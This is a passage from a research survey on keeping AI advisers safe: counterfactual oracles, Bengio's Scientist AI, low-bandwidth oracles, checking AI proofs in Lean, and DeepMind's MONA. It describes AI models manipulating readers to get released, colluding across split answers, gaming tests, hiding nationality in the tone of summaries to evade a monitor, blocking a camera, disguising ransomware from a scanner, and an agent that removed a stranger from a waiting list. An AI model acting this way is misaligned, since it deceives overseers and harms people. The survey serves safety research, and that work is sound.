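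The zero reward in read cases is essential. Suppose the designers also scored the AI in those cases to collect more data. With a 1% chance of erasure, the expected reward would then be 0.009 + 0.792 = 0.801 for honesty and 0.002 + 0.99 = 0.992 for manipulation. Honesty would have the higher expected reward only if erasure happened in more than about 22% of cases.

The third row neither rewards nor penalizes manipulation. The AI would be indifferent between two equally accurate answers, even if one of them misled its readers. Some participants in the *problems with counterfactual oracles* discussion feared that an untrained AI, trying out answers roughly at random, might hit on a text that persuades people to release it. Others thought the chance of this was negligible, since nothing pushes the AI towards such a text. Their reply is convincing for long persuasive essays, which chance almost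 never produces, but weaker for small distortions, because many slightly misleading answers could be about as accurate as the best one.

### Doing without real erasures

Actually erasing answers leaves some questions unanswered, and several later designs keep the reasoning but avoid this loss. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the planning world, the model that the AI uses to choose its answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking a trained predictor how likely an event is, assuming that the predictor's output has no influence, for example because somebody deletes it immediately.

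*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also points out that if the imagined case contradicts everything in the predictor's training data, the probability is undefined and any number could look valid. The exempt channel had the same problem when only the AI could write on the wire. Occasional real erasures avoid this problem because the unread case then sometimes happens, and a machine can check it. They don't resolve the more basic objection in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) that the assumption is false by the time anyone reads the answer.

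### Picking the training cases after the answer

The derivation describes an AI that already understands how its reward works, but most current AI systems learn from examples instead. Wei Dai (2019) explains in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that, for such systems, each erasure is a training case. A program compares the system's answer with the correct answer, called the label, and adjusts the system to reduce the error. When there is no erasure, people use the answer and the system learns nothing from it.

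For this to work, the label must not depend on the system's answer. In Alice's case, the label is the share price on the day, and nobody involved in setting that price has seen the forecast. People can also produce the label, as long as they see only the question. Dai would use a very simple program to compare the answer with the label, such as one that measures the distance between two numbers, because the system might be able to exploit a more complicated program through its answer.

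Dai found that Christiano had arrived at much the same idea in a different way. In *human in the counterfactual loop*, Christiano considers machines that trade assets or operate heavy equipment and make far too many decisions for people to review. Whenever such a machine needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of perhaps 0.001%. If the coin comes up heads, the machine consults a person. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction. At this rate, a machine that makes a million decisions a day would consult a person about ten times a day. Because consultations are so rare, the person can spend hours on each one, or a whole group can discuss it.

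*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* compares this method with the usual practice of collecting labelled examples, training a system on them and then deploying it. Those examples may become less relevant as the world changes, and they may contain accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Christiano would keep training the system while people use it, choosing the training cases at random after the system has answered. If the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, it cannot treat them differently from the rest, so good behaviour in training is evidence of equally good behaviour in use. Christiano considers this more than most present-day systems need, and values it mainly as a model for extreme cases.

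The guarantee concerns how often the system gives bad answers and does not ensure that each one is caught. Suppose that one answer in a million is dangerous and that 1% of cases are training cases, in which nobody reads the answer. Dangerous answers are no more common among read answers than among unread ones, but people still read 99% of them. The method is therefore good at exposing a system that would behave well only when checked, but much less useful against a rare answer that does irreversible damage the first time anyone reads it.

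The zero reward makes it harder for a system to learn. With a 1% chance of erasure, 99 out of every 100 answers get a reward of zero, however good they are. In the *problems with counterfactual oracles* discussion, one participant worried that this might stop the system from ever learning what a good answer is. Another suggested skipping the update whenever people read the answer, and the first agreed that this would solve the problem. Learning from one case in a hundred is still slow, so they also discussed training the system in isolation first and using the random cases to keep it up to date.

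### Which questions people can ask

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to put to such systems. His announcement, *Contest*, warns that safety restricts users, who cannot ask whatever they like or have a long conversation to clarify what they mean. A question has to concern something that will happen, or that people can make happen, even though nobody has seen the answer. A machine must also be able to score the outcome by a fixed date. After the first entries came in, Armstrong asked contestants to state how long each episode would last and how they would calculate the score.

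| Question | What people do if erasure happens | What the machine compares with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What will these shares cost in a year? | Nothing special | The price on that day |
| Will this treatment work? | Give the treatment anyway | Whether the patient recovers |
| Which research team should we fund? | Fund teams chosen at random | How well those teams do |
| What would experts write about this problem? | Have the experts write it | The experts' text |

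The AI's answer to the treatment question is misleading if the doctor waits for the AI's approval before treating. Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of recovering with the treatment and a 30% chance without it. If erasure happens and the doctor then withholds the treatment, the machine scores the AI on an untreated patient. The AI's best forecast of recovery is therefore 30%, and a doctor who reads it will wrongly conclude that the treatment is poor. To get a forecast of 80%, the doctor has to commit in advance to giving the treatment whenever erasure happens.

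Keeping this commitment can harm patients. If 1,000 patients each have a 1% chance that their forecast is erased, about ten will receive the treatment even if the hidden forecast was that it would kill them. That may be acceptable for a choice between two ordinary drugs, but not for a treatment that the doctor would refuse to give without a favourable forecast. So the design is hardest to use when a bad option would do serious harm, which is also when advance warning is most valuable.

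Asking which option to choose is harder still, because the recommendation is in the answer and erasure hides it. In *Contest*, Armstrong gives the example of a fund that has to choose among a million AI safety projects. The users commit to picking two teams at random if the answer is erased, funding them for a year and comparing the results. They then ask the AI which team it expects to beat the others most consistently.

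If the machine can score the AI only when the first team drawn is the one the AI named, the chance of a score is one in a million. With a 1% chance of erasure as well, the AI would receive a score about once in 100 million questions. An AI that understands the rules would still name the best team, because the same tiny factor applies to every team. A system that has to learn from scored cases would hardly ever see one, so it would have to be very good at predicting a project's performance from other evidence.

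The comet question qualifies more easily. The laser's crew can ask where the comet will be at a certain moment before it reaches the Earth, and instruments can record its position whether or not anyone has read the answer. But if the answer is erased, the crew has no coordinates and may not ask again. A 1% chance of erasure would therefore put the planet at roughly a 1% risk. Armstrong prefers rarer erasure, which would help here, since a one-in-a-billion chance gives an AI that understands its reward the same incentive.

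In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), Armstrong reported that the best suggestions for this design used the AI to speed up difficult human work. Dai won with several of them. In one, the AI predicts the best posts on a forum for AI safety researchers over some future period. If erasure happens, the researchers write their posts without seeing the prediction, readers vote on them, and a program measures how closely the prediction resembles the winners. Otherwise the researchers can read the predicted posts immediately. If a piece of work takes a team a month and the chance of erasure is 1%, then 100 such questions would take about one month of the team's time and provide 99 results at once.

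Dai considered this fairly safe, because the AI would only show researchers something similar to what they would have written themselves. This also limits the AI's usefulness. It can save people a great deal of time by predicting their work, but it has no incentive to give them an idea they would not have reached in the period it is predicting.

Another of Dai's entries has the AI predict what a committee of people would recommend doing next, then carries out that recommendation automatically. The committee meets only when erasure happens. Christiano's trading machine similarly acts on feedback that nobody has given. Both systems can use erasure to reward accurate predictions of human judgement, but in most cases neither includes a human decision. The erasure design removes the AI's reason to manipulate a reader, but lets its users decide whether anyone reads the answer.

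## The view that a predictor can be trained to have no stake in what people do

The erasure design gives a reward-seeking AI no reward for persuading a reader. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build an AI that pursues no reward at all. He and his colleagues proposed it, under the name Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025). In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, to develop it with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). In July 2026, he and colleagues published a mathematical argument that such a system would be safe.

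Under erasure, the AI that forecasts a share price for Alice still has a stake in the price, because the price sometimes affects its score. Scientist AI finishes its training before Alice asks anything and learns only from records that already exist, so the price never affects the predictor's score, whether or not she reads the forecast. Bengio and colleagues describe earlier work on oracles as an attempt to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They want to train the AI inside the box instead, so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

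This approach also avoids the drawbacks of erasure. Every question can be answered, and doctors can see the forecast before they commit to a treatment. People can also ask questions whose answers no machine could score, such as what somebody intended.

### Where an AI's goals come from

Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), traces the goals of current AI systems to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate the writing of people who were pursuing their own goals. In the second, trial and error makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, and after training ends the model still behaves as if rewards were coming. Some rewards depend on the approval of human raters, whom a model can flatter or deceive.

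Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act. They would limit the last two and let intelligence grow. Restricting an AI to answering questions limits only its means to act, so most of their design concerns goals. They change the training data so that the predictor does not imitate people's goals, and the training signal so that no goal earns a reward.

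### Recording claims as claims

Bengio and colleagues would label every record before training. A direct measurement, the output of a program or a proved theorem would count as a fact. They would record almost everything else as a statement made by a particular source at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society has stated that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The predictor would learn that the Society said this and would have to infer whether the claim is true.

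To make the predictor work out why a record exists, the design adds a component called the Explainer, which proposes possible reasons. When somebody makes a claim, one of those reasons must be that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to become the main explanations, because a single fact can account for similar statements by thousands of people who have never met.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that states that its product is safe. Suppose the predictor starts with a probability of 0.5 that the product is safe. Suppose also that companies make this statement about 95% of safe products and 80% of unsafe ones. Then

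P(safe | statement) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.54

The probability that the statement would be made was 0.875, which is the number a system learning to imitate companies would need. A system that keeps claims apart from facts can estimate separately how likely a claim is to be made and how likely it is to be true. It also does not need to continue a sales pitch or a threat in its author's style, because it uses the text only as evidence about the person who wrote it.

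One objection is that nearly all records of politics and everyday life are claims, so the predictor might never learn what the wording reserved for facts means in those areas. It could instead predict what people would say. Bengio and colleagues would test for this, for instance by asking the same question in both wordings, in several languages and in contradictory forms. They have specified what the labelling must achieve but have not yet finished a method for it. They also would not start from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people.

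### One right answer to every question

The calculation about the company's product is an example of Bayesian updating. It starts with a prior, the probabilities held before seeing the evidence, and uses the evidence to revise them into a posterior. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to do this for every statement it might be asked about. Its prior would favour short explanations of the world, and its evidence would be the whole labelled dataset.

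Once the designers have chosen the prior and the dataset, the posterior gives exactly one probability for each question, and no preference about the outcome enters the calculation. This is what Bengio and colleagues mean by honesty. A predictor that is honest in this sense can still be wrong, since the data may be misleading or incomplete.

No computer can calculate this posterior exactly, so they would train a neural network, Q, to approximate it. They require a loss J that measures Q's error and is zero only when Q matches the posterior on every question. More computing power should then bring Q closer to the posterior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* contrasts this with current systems, which tend to become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

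The predictor answers with a probability, which leaves much less room for persuasion than an essay does. However, the system can also show users the chain of statements that the Explainer proposed, and they may find it convincing.

### Keeping consequences out of training

The design relies on consequence-invariant training to keep the predictor from acquiring a stake in what people do. The effects of the predictor's released answers must not influence how it is updated or which saved version the designers keep.

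Suppose two versions of the predictor fit the existing records equally well. The rule forbids LawZero from releasing both for a month and keeping the one whose share-price forecasts were more accurate, because that would favor a version whose forecasts moved the market in the predicted direction. LawZero may still add the month's prices to a larger dataset for a later training run, where they count as ordinary records.

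The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Its designers would train it to answer questions such as "What would the price be if the system announced a forecast of $50?" It should treat the announcement as an outside action, which can change the future but gives no new evidence about the past. A separate layer of software then handles forecasts that alter their own outcomes.

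Bengio and colleagues also express the rule as a symmetry. Let σ be a relabelling that exchanges some future outcomes for others, leaves the past alone and preserves every prior probability. The loss has to satisfy

J(Q) = J(σQ)

The symmetry excludes a preference between two future events that are equally probable under the prior. Suppose a predictor gets a lower loss only because its answers bring about the first event. If the relabelling exchanges the two events, the relabelled predictor brings about the second, so it would have to get a higher loss, which the symmetry does not allow.

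One of their examples is a counter that moves one step left or right, and is more likely to move right when the released forecast gives that direction a higher probability. If a consequence-invariant predictor's forecasts make a move right more likely at −3, they must make a move left more likely by the same amount at +3. Such a predictor cannot steer the counter to +5 from every starting point, but it could steer it to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

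The protection therefore depends on a harmful outcome having equally probable counterparts, which are easy to find for a counter but much harder for an election. Bengio and colleagues call this dependence a critical caveat but do not analyse how far it limits the protection. They require only the training to be symmetrical, because an imperfect predictor will almost certainly have some lopsided errors, and they acknowledge that outsiders would find even the training's symmetry difficult to check.

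### When the software withholds an answer

The predictor's output reaches users only through a surrounding program, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold. The scaffold decides what to release, and it includes a guardrail that uses the predictor to estimate whether an answer would make a specified harm more likely.

Write H for the harm and q for the answer. The guardrail calculates the excess log-odds of harm,

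excess = logit Q(H | release q) − logit Q(H | withhold q)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). A negative excess counts as zero. If the excess reaches a threshold α, the user receives no prediction.

Suppose α is 0.5 and releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%. The excess is about 1.1, so the guardrail withholds the answer. If the probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, the excess is about 0.008 and the guardrail releases the answer, although it adds the same 0.2 percentage points of risk. The guardrail therefore allows a smaller increase in risk when harm is rare than when it is already likely.

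The guardrail covers only H, so it avoids the problem that the comet posed for an impact penalty. If H is the destruction of life on Earth, the coordinates make H less likely. The excess is therefore zero, and the laser's crew receives the coordinates.

But the designers have to define H, which a general impact penalty was meant to make unnecessary. Bengio and colleagues accept that a definition able to withstand an AI's search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think a less perfect definition is enough here, since H affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. This is a good answer for a predictor with no goals, but it is weaker when the guardrail checks proposals from another AI, which may well search for harmful plans that the definition misses.

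The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. If H were misuse of the laser, the guardrail might withhold the coordinates, and the comet would hit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* suggests estimating a range for the probability of harm, applying the threshold to the upper end of that range, and adding a third option of deferring the decision.

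Small risks can also add up. Ten answers that each have an excess of 0.4 would all pass, but if their effects add, the total is 4, enough to raise a 0.1% probability of harm to about 5%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, for the whole period of use. They have to assume that a guardrail based on the exact posterior would stay within it.

### How rare a dangerous predictor has to be

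Training always stops at an imperfect predictor, and the safety theorem concerns which one. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with never answering. They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by loss, so that those in each band are about equally far from the posterior.

Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. Let C be the most that training can multiply this share within a band. The theorem is

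P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training can make such predictors up to a thousand times more common, the probability that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, but it is hard to show that C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either in practice.

The argument that R is small relies on harms that no single mistake could cause. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor serving as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need to influence each of them gradually over 100 critical turns of conversation, and the predictor would have to wrongly judge all 10,000 turns safe. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

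The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariant training. Because nothing in this training rewards harmful effects, dangerous predictors could become more common only by accident, for example if a feature that helps a network fit the data also made it underestimate harm.

The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is only illustrative, and the theorem does not assume that the errors are independent. They could have a common cause. One false assumption, that constant flattery is harmless, might lead a predictor to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of the predictors in a band made this assumption, the dangerous share would be at least 1%.

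Bengio and colleagues answer that such a broad error would increase the loss, because they require a minimum share of the training questions to be about safety. The error should also conflict with the predictor's predictions about similar cases. But a higher loss only moves the predictor into another band, and R is the largest share in any band.

An untrained network can raise the same problem without any particular false belief or thousands of carefully coordinated errors. If it gives every event the same probability, the excess is zero for every proposal, so the chatbot's guardrail lets everything through. The same network would be harmless as an adviser, though, because its answers contain no information.

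Bengio and colleagues also have a simpler result for a predictor that has almost reached the posterior. If more training brings the predictor ever closer to the posterior, and a guardrail based on the exact posterior is safe, then the deployed system becomes safe in the limit. The result requires no assumption about how rare dangerous predictors are, but it gives no guarantee for a predictor whose training stops early.

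Researchers could test the rarity assumption by training many networks and searching each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though finding none would not prove it.

### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers harm that arises because the predictor itself has developed something like a hidden goal, but not mistakes such as overlooking a danger because the dataset contains too little evidence of it. Its measure of danger also uses the posterior's estimate of harm, which may differ from the real risk.

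Bengio and colleagues also don't count misuse, such as using an accurate answer to hurt somebody, as a fault in the predictor. They leave for future work the safety of agents built on the predictor, deliberate attacks on the system, and interactions between several predictors.

There is no experimental evidence yet that the training would produce a disinterested predictor. The July 2026 paper is purely theoretical, and Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The experiment described on LawZero's research page tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, not Scientist AI. The researchers either switched off some of a model's internal activity or added random noise to it while the model processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could detect and locate the disturbance easily,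 often with perfect accuracy. Developers have switched off activity in this way during training and sometimes add noise afterwards, so a model might learn to tell whether it is in training. That would be a concern for any method that relies on a system behaving the same way during and after training.

### Who decides when software acts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes three uses for Scientist AI: helping human scientists with their research, checking the actions of other AI systems, and helping researchers build more intelligent AI safely. In the first, a person reads the prediction and decides what to do. According to Be Giant, however, LawZero will start with the second, in which the software blocks another AI's action if the estimated risk is above a threshold.

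In the system Lu and Bengio describe, people would choose the goals, the limits on what the AI may do, the harms to avoid, the risk thresholds and the kinds of decision that need human approval. The scaffold would then propose actions, and the software would compare their predicted risks with the thresholds. It could allow the action, request a different plan, refer the decision to a person or fall back on a safer action.

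Their example is a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix a vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. If the risks are within the limits, the software installs the patch and no person needs to see the prediction. People made their decision in advance by writing the rules, and they may not have anticipated the case that comes up.

Lu and Bengio recount an ABC News story about an Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person on the list. The man told it to undo the change immediately, but it could not. A guardrail might have stopped the agent or made it ask him first, if somebody had defined harm broadly enough to include a stranger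 losing a place on a waiting list.

The scaffold can also turn predictions into goal-directed behaviour. If it uses the predictor to rate a thousand plans and carries out the one most likely to succeed, the whole system pursues a goal even though the predictor has none. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their predictor may be an agent, and want its goals written in the scaffold, where people can inspect them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, Bengio suggested that such agents might be more capable than current ones, though the host, Rob Wiblin, noted that not everyone is convinced.

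## The view that a human decision protects only when the advice can be checked

Erasure and consequence-invariant training are both meant to remove an AI's reason to mislead people. A middle position is that sending an AI's impact through people helps only as far as those people can tell good advice from bad.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 plans and 50 of them are harmful. A reader who approves every good plan and a tenth of the harmful ones carries out 955 plans, 5 of them harmful, so the harmful share falls from 5% to about 0.5%. A second reader can't tell good plans from harmful ones and approves 80% of each, or 760 good plans and 40 harmful ones. The harmful share stays at 5%, as it would if the reader rejected plans at random.

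People can make an AI's advice easier to check by allowing only short answers from a list they have examined, by asking for answers they can test without trusting the AI, or by rewarding the AI for plans that make sense to them before anyone acts on those plans.

### A short list of allowed answers

Besides erasure, Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a design they call the low-bandwidth oracle. They assume the worst case, in which the AI will try to escape and at least one possible message would persuade its users to release it. An AI that can write anything will send that message, so the users restrict it to a list of answers that leaves the message out. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the users estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

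Limiting the length of an answer lets people do some of the checking before they ask the question. A five-bit answer has 32 possible values, and a person can think about each one. Nobody can examine every possible message of even 100 bytes, roughly one sentence, so for ordinary text users have to rely on their estimate of how short a dangerous message could be.

Unlike under erasure, the users read every answer, act on it and reward the AI afterwards. For example, they might list some companies and ask whose shares will do best over the next week. If |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the final rank of the company the AI names, with 1 for the best, the reward is

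R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

With 32 companies, the AI receives 1 for naming the best, about 0.97 for the second best and 0 for the worst.

Scoring every answer makes some questions easier to ask. To choose a research project, the users can fund the one the AI names and another drawn at random, then reward the AI for how much better its choice did. Their comparison can be entirely subjective. Under erasure, the AI might be scored only if a random draw happened to pick the project it had named.

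The short list protects people from persuasion much better than from error. A one-word "yes" is very unlikely to talk anyone into releasing the AI, but it can still be the wrong answer to "Is this drug safe?"

### When announcing the answer changes it

Because people act on the answer before the AI receives its reward, the AI can gain from an answer that makes itself true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". Add a blank answer ∅ to the list, to stand for the AI staying silent. The condition is

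argmax 𝔼(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax 𝔼(R(o′)), with o′ ranging over L

The left side is the answer that would turn out best if the AI said nothing. The right side is the answer that earns the most when the AI gives it. If the two are the same, the AI gives the answer it would give if nobody were going to read it.

Suppose that without any announcement, shares in a company called Alder would rise by 8%, shares in Birch by 5%, and all others by less. Investors follow the AI's advice and push up whichever share it names by another 2 percentage points. If the AI names Alder, Alder rises by 10% and comes first. If it names Birch, Birch rises by 7%, which is still less than Alder's 8%. Alder is the best answer either way, so the question passes.

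Now suppose investors push the named share up by 5 percentage points. Naming Birch makes it rise by 10%, ahead of Alder's 8%, so either answer earns full marks and the AI has no reason to prefer Alder, which would have risen more if neither had been named. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions like this the worst to ask, because the AI can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

The question passes as long as the push is smaller than the 3-point gap between the two companies. But the users don't know the gap, since it is part of what they are asking. They can be fairly confident that a question passes only when an announcement would hardly affect the outcome, as with the position of a comet.

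### Two safe answers that are unsafe together

Suppose the users are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one AI for the first 5 bits and a second AI for the rest. Each AI chooses from 32 safe messages, but together they choose from 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations that nobody has examined. One of those combinations might get both AIs released.

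Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution depends on whether people can check the first half of the answer by itself. If the first AI predicts which of 32 strips of sky a comet will cross, a telescope may be able to confirm the prediction. The users can then reward the first AI and shut it down before asking the second AI for the position within the strip, so the first AI gains nothing from the second answer.

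However, nobody can tell whether half of the combination to a safe is right until the other half arrives. Both AIs are then still waiting for their rewards when the users read the complete message, so each can gain by supplying its half of a dangerous message. A single AI that answers a series of questions can also gain by spreading such a message across its answers, if it cares about its total reward. As with erasure, the AI must therefore care only about the reward for its next answer.

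Breaking a long answer into pieces is therefore risky. One commenter on *Reduced impact AI* suggested splitting an n-bit question into n one-bit questions. Another warned that AIs answering separate parts could collude to produce the same output as a single AI with a wide channel.

The second commenter also doubted that every question has a safe range of answers. If the range is too narrow, the AI can only send something useless and the comet hits, but if it is too wide, the AI can pursue its goal through the message. The commenter thought there might be no range in between for the question of how to build the moon laser in the first place. This objection seems right for a complete set of building instructions, which would run to thousands of pages. Engineers could still ask many small questions and check the answers one at a time, though they would have to do most of the designing themselves.

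### Answers that a test can check

A long answer can be safe to rely on if people can test it without trusting its author. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns logic puzzles that involve setting many true-or-false variables to satisfy a long list of conditions. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on October 26, 2026 that the company's AI had refuted it.

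The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a program can check. The program accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, so persuasive writing has no effect on it. People can rely on a theorem that passes, even if its author is far cleverer than they are and wants to deceive them.

They do have to make sure that the program checked the theorem they care about. theHigherGeometer (2026), writing on a social network for mathematicians, quotes a count by the Xena Project, a blog about mathematics in Lean. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code for about 38 does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one of these papers, OpenAI claims to prove an algebra conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the program has not checked the proof of the conjecture.

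Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, made this comparison for the Exponential Time Hypothesis in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. Szeider finds that the Lean code correctly states the intended result, with a weaker limit on the running time than the paper gives. The weaker limit still grows more slowly than an exponential, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

If people leave the comparison to an AI at this stage, they may again have to trust the author. Anthropic announced its own refutation of the same hypothesis on the same day. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper as stating that AI models, not a mechanical check, compared the Lean proof with the printed one. Readers of the printed proof therefore rely partly on copies of the AI that wrote it.

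Even a true theorem can be poor advice if people misunderstand what follows from it. Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a puzzle that large, so the algorithm saves no time on any puzzle people could give it. OpenAI's paper does not state this number. The company describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

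### When most answers fail the test

A test can also make an unreliable adviser useful. In November 2026, OpenAI presented proteins that its AI models had designed, and about 11% of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests. Nobody should act on advice this unreliable without checking it. But if each design has an independent 11% chance of success, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that works, and loses some time and materials on the failures.

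A protein that passes a test for binding its target could still be toxic, and the laboratory would need other experiments to find out. If 1,000 designs would pass, an AI that can predict which ones can choose among them for its own reasons. That gives it about as much freedom as choosing a 10-bit message. More tests would narrow the choice, as long as people think to test for the right things.

Advice is much harder to check when its effects take years to appear. Suppose a government asks an AI for a plan to reform its schools. A child who starts at five and leaves at eighteen would spend 13 years in the new system, and the only full test of the plan is to carry it out. The government can't try 20 plans on the same children and keep the best. A good record on questions whose answers can be checked quickly is some reassurance, but a deceptive AI would have good reason to answer those honestly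 and mislead people only when nobody could check.

### Rewarding a plan before anyone carries it out

For such plans, people have to judge for themselves whether the plan makes sense. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method from Google DeepMind that rewards the AI according to this judgement and ignores how the plan turns out. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The researchers tested the method on AI agents that take actions themselves, but the same principle could apply to an AI that only gives advice.

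The usual method of training by trial and error is reinforcement learning. In a situation s, it favours the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + V(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and V is the total reward the AI can expect from then on. The AI therefore learns to set up later rewards, including by methods that no person understands. Farquhar and colleagues are most concerned with plans that earn a high reward in an undesired way and need at least two steps to do so. For example, an AI might disable a sensor and then do something that the sensor would have caught.

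MONA replaces the future rewards with approval:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

The approval A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what the action leads to. An AI trained this way can still learn long plans, but only through steps that look useful to the overseer at the time.

In *MONA*, their blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare human understanding to a spotlight at night. Other research aims to widen the beam so that people can judge more of what an AI does, whereas the MONA method aims to avoid giving the AI a reason to leave the beam.

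The paper gives the example of an AI that learns to make money by sending ransomware. A scanner looks for malicious code in its outgoing messages. If the developers penalize the AI for the scanner's warnings in ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA it has no reason to learn this, because compressing the code doesn't look useful to the overseer, even if the overseer has never thought about this trick.

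### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether a later reward could affect how the model learned to take an earlier step.

In the first setting, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model had learned to exploit this gap. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better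 on high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to grant the loan from the summary alone. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model still had an incentive to use nationality, because it indicated the right decision in every case, while cash flow did so in only 70%.

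The ordinary model scored almost perfectly without setting off the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. Given two applications that differed only in whether the applicant was Welsh or English, it described the same finances more negatively for the English applicant. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about the 70% that is possible without nationality, and the same change did not affect its score.

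The monitor mattered very little. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid them in the tone of the summaries. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. A person who read the summaries would probably have found nothing wrong, so this is the strongest evidence that people can approve advice they have not really checked.

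The third setting is a simple game on a small grid. The AI should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The AI can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Each box earns 1 point and each move costs 0.01, with a limit of 50 moves, so the second box is always worth the extra moves. Ordinary training taught the AI to block the camera, but MONA did not. MONA also corrected an AI that was already blocking the camera every time when training began.

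### Approval that depends on results

The protection depends on the overseer not looking ahead. In one version of the loan experiment, a summary's approval depended on whether a fixed copy of the model made the right decision when given that summary. The AI soon learned to put nationality into the tone again, because the tone influenced the copy's decision.

Farquhar and colleagues expect a similar problem if the overseer consults better forecasters. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

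In the safest version Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. This rules out plans the overseer could recognise as good but not carry out. The researchers expect it will often be better to approve a step whose value the overseer can see, assuming the AI will do the rest.

### What the method gives up

An AI trained with MONA will almost always earn less of the reward its designers measure, because it does not learn to maximise the total. The designers wanted this in the loan experiment, but elsewhere it could mean losing good ideas. The paper's example is a famous move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which top players first took for a blunder and an overseer would not have approved in advance. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better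 monitoring first.

MONA does not limit the AI to what the overseer could achieve. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert would earn after the step, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. The agent always picks the best step by the expert's own standards, while the expert may not.

The proof assumes accurate approval, which real overseers may not be able to give. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced accurate approval in the camera game with approval from simple programs trained on examples to recognise good and bad behaviour. The first two rows below come from data that Google DeepMind released with its paper, and the last is Heath's best run with learned approval.

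| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
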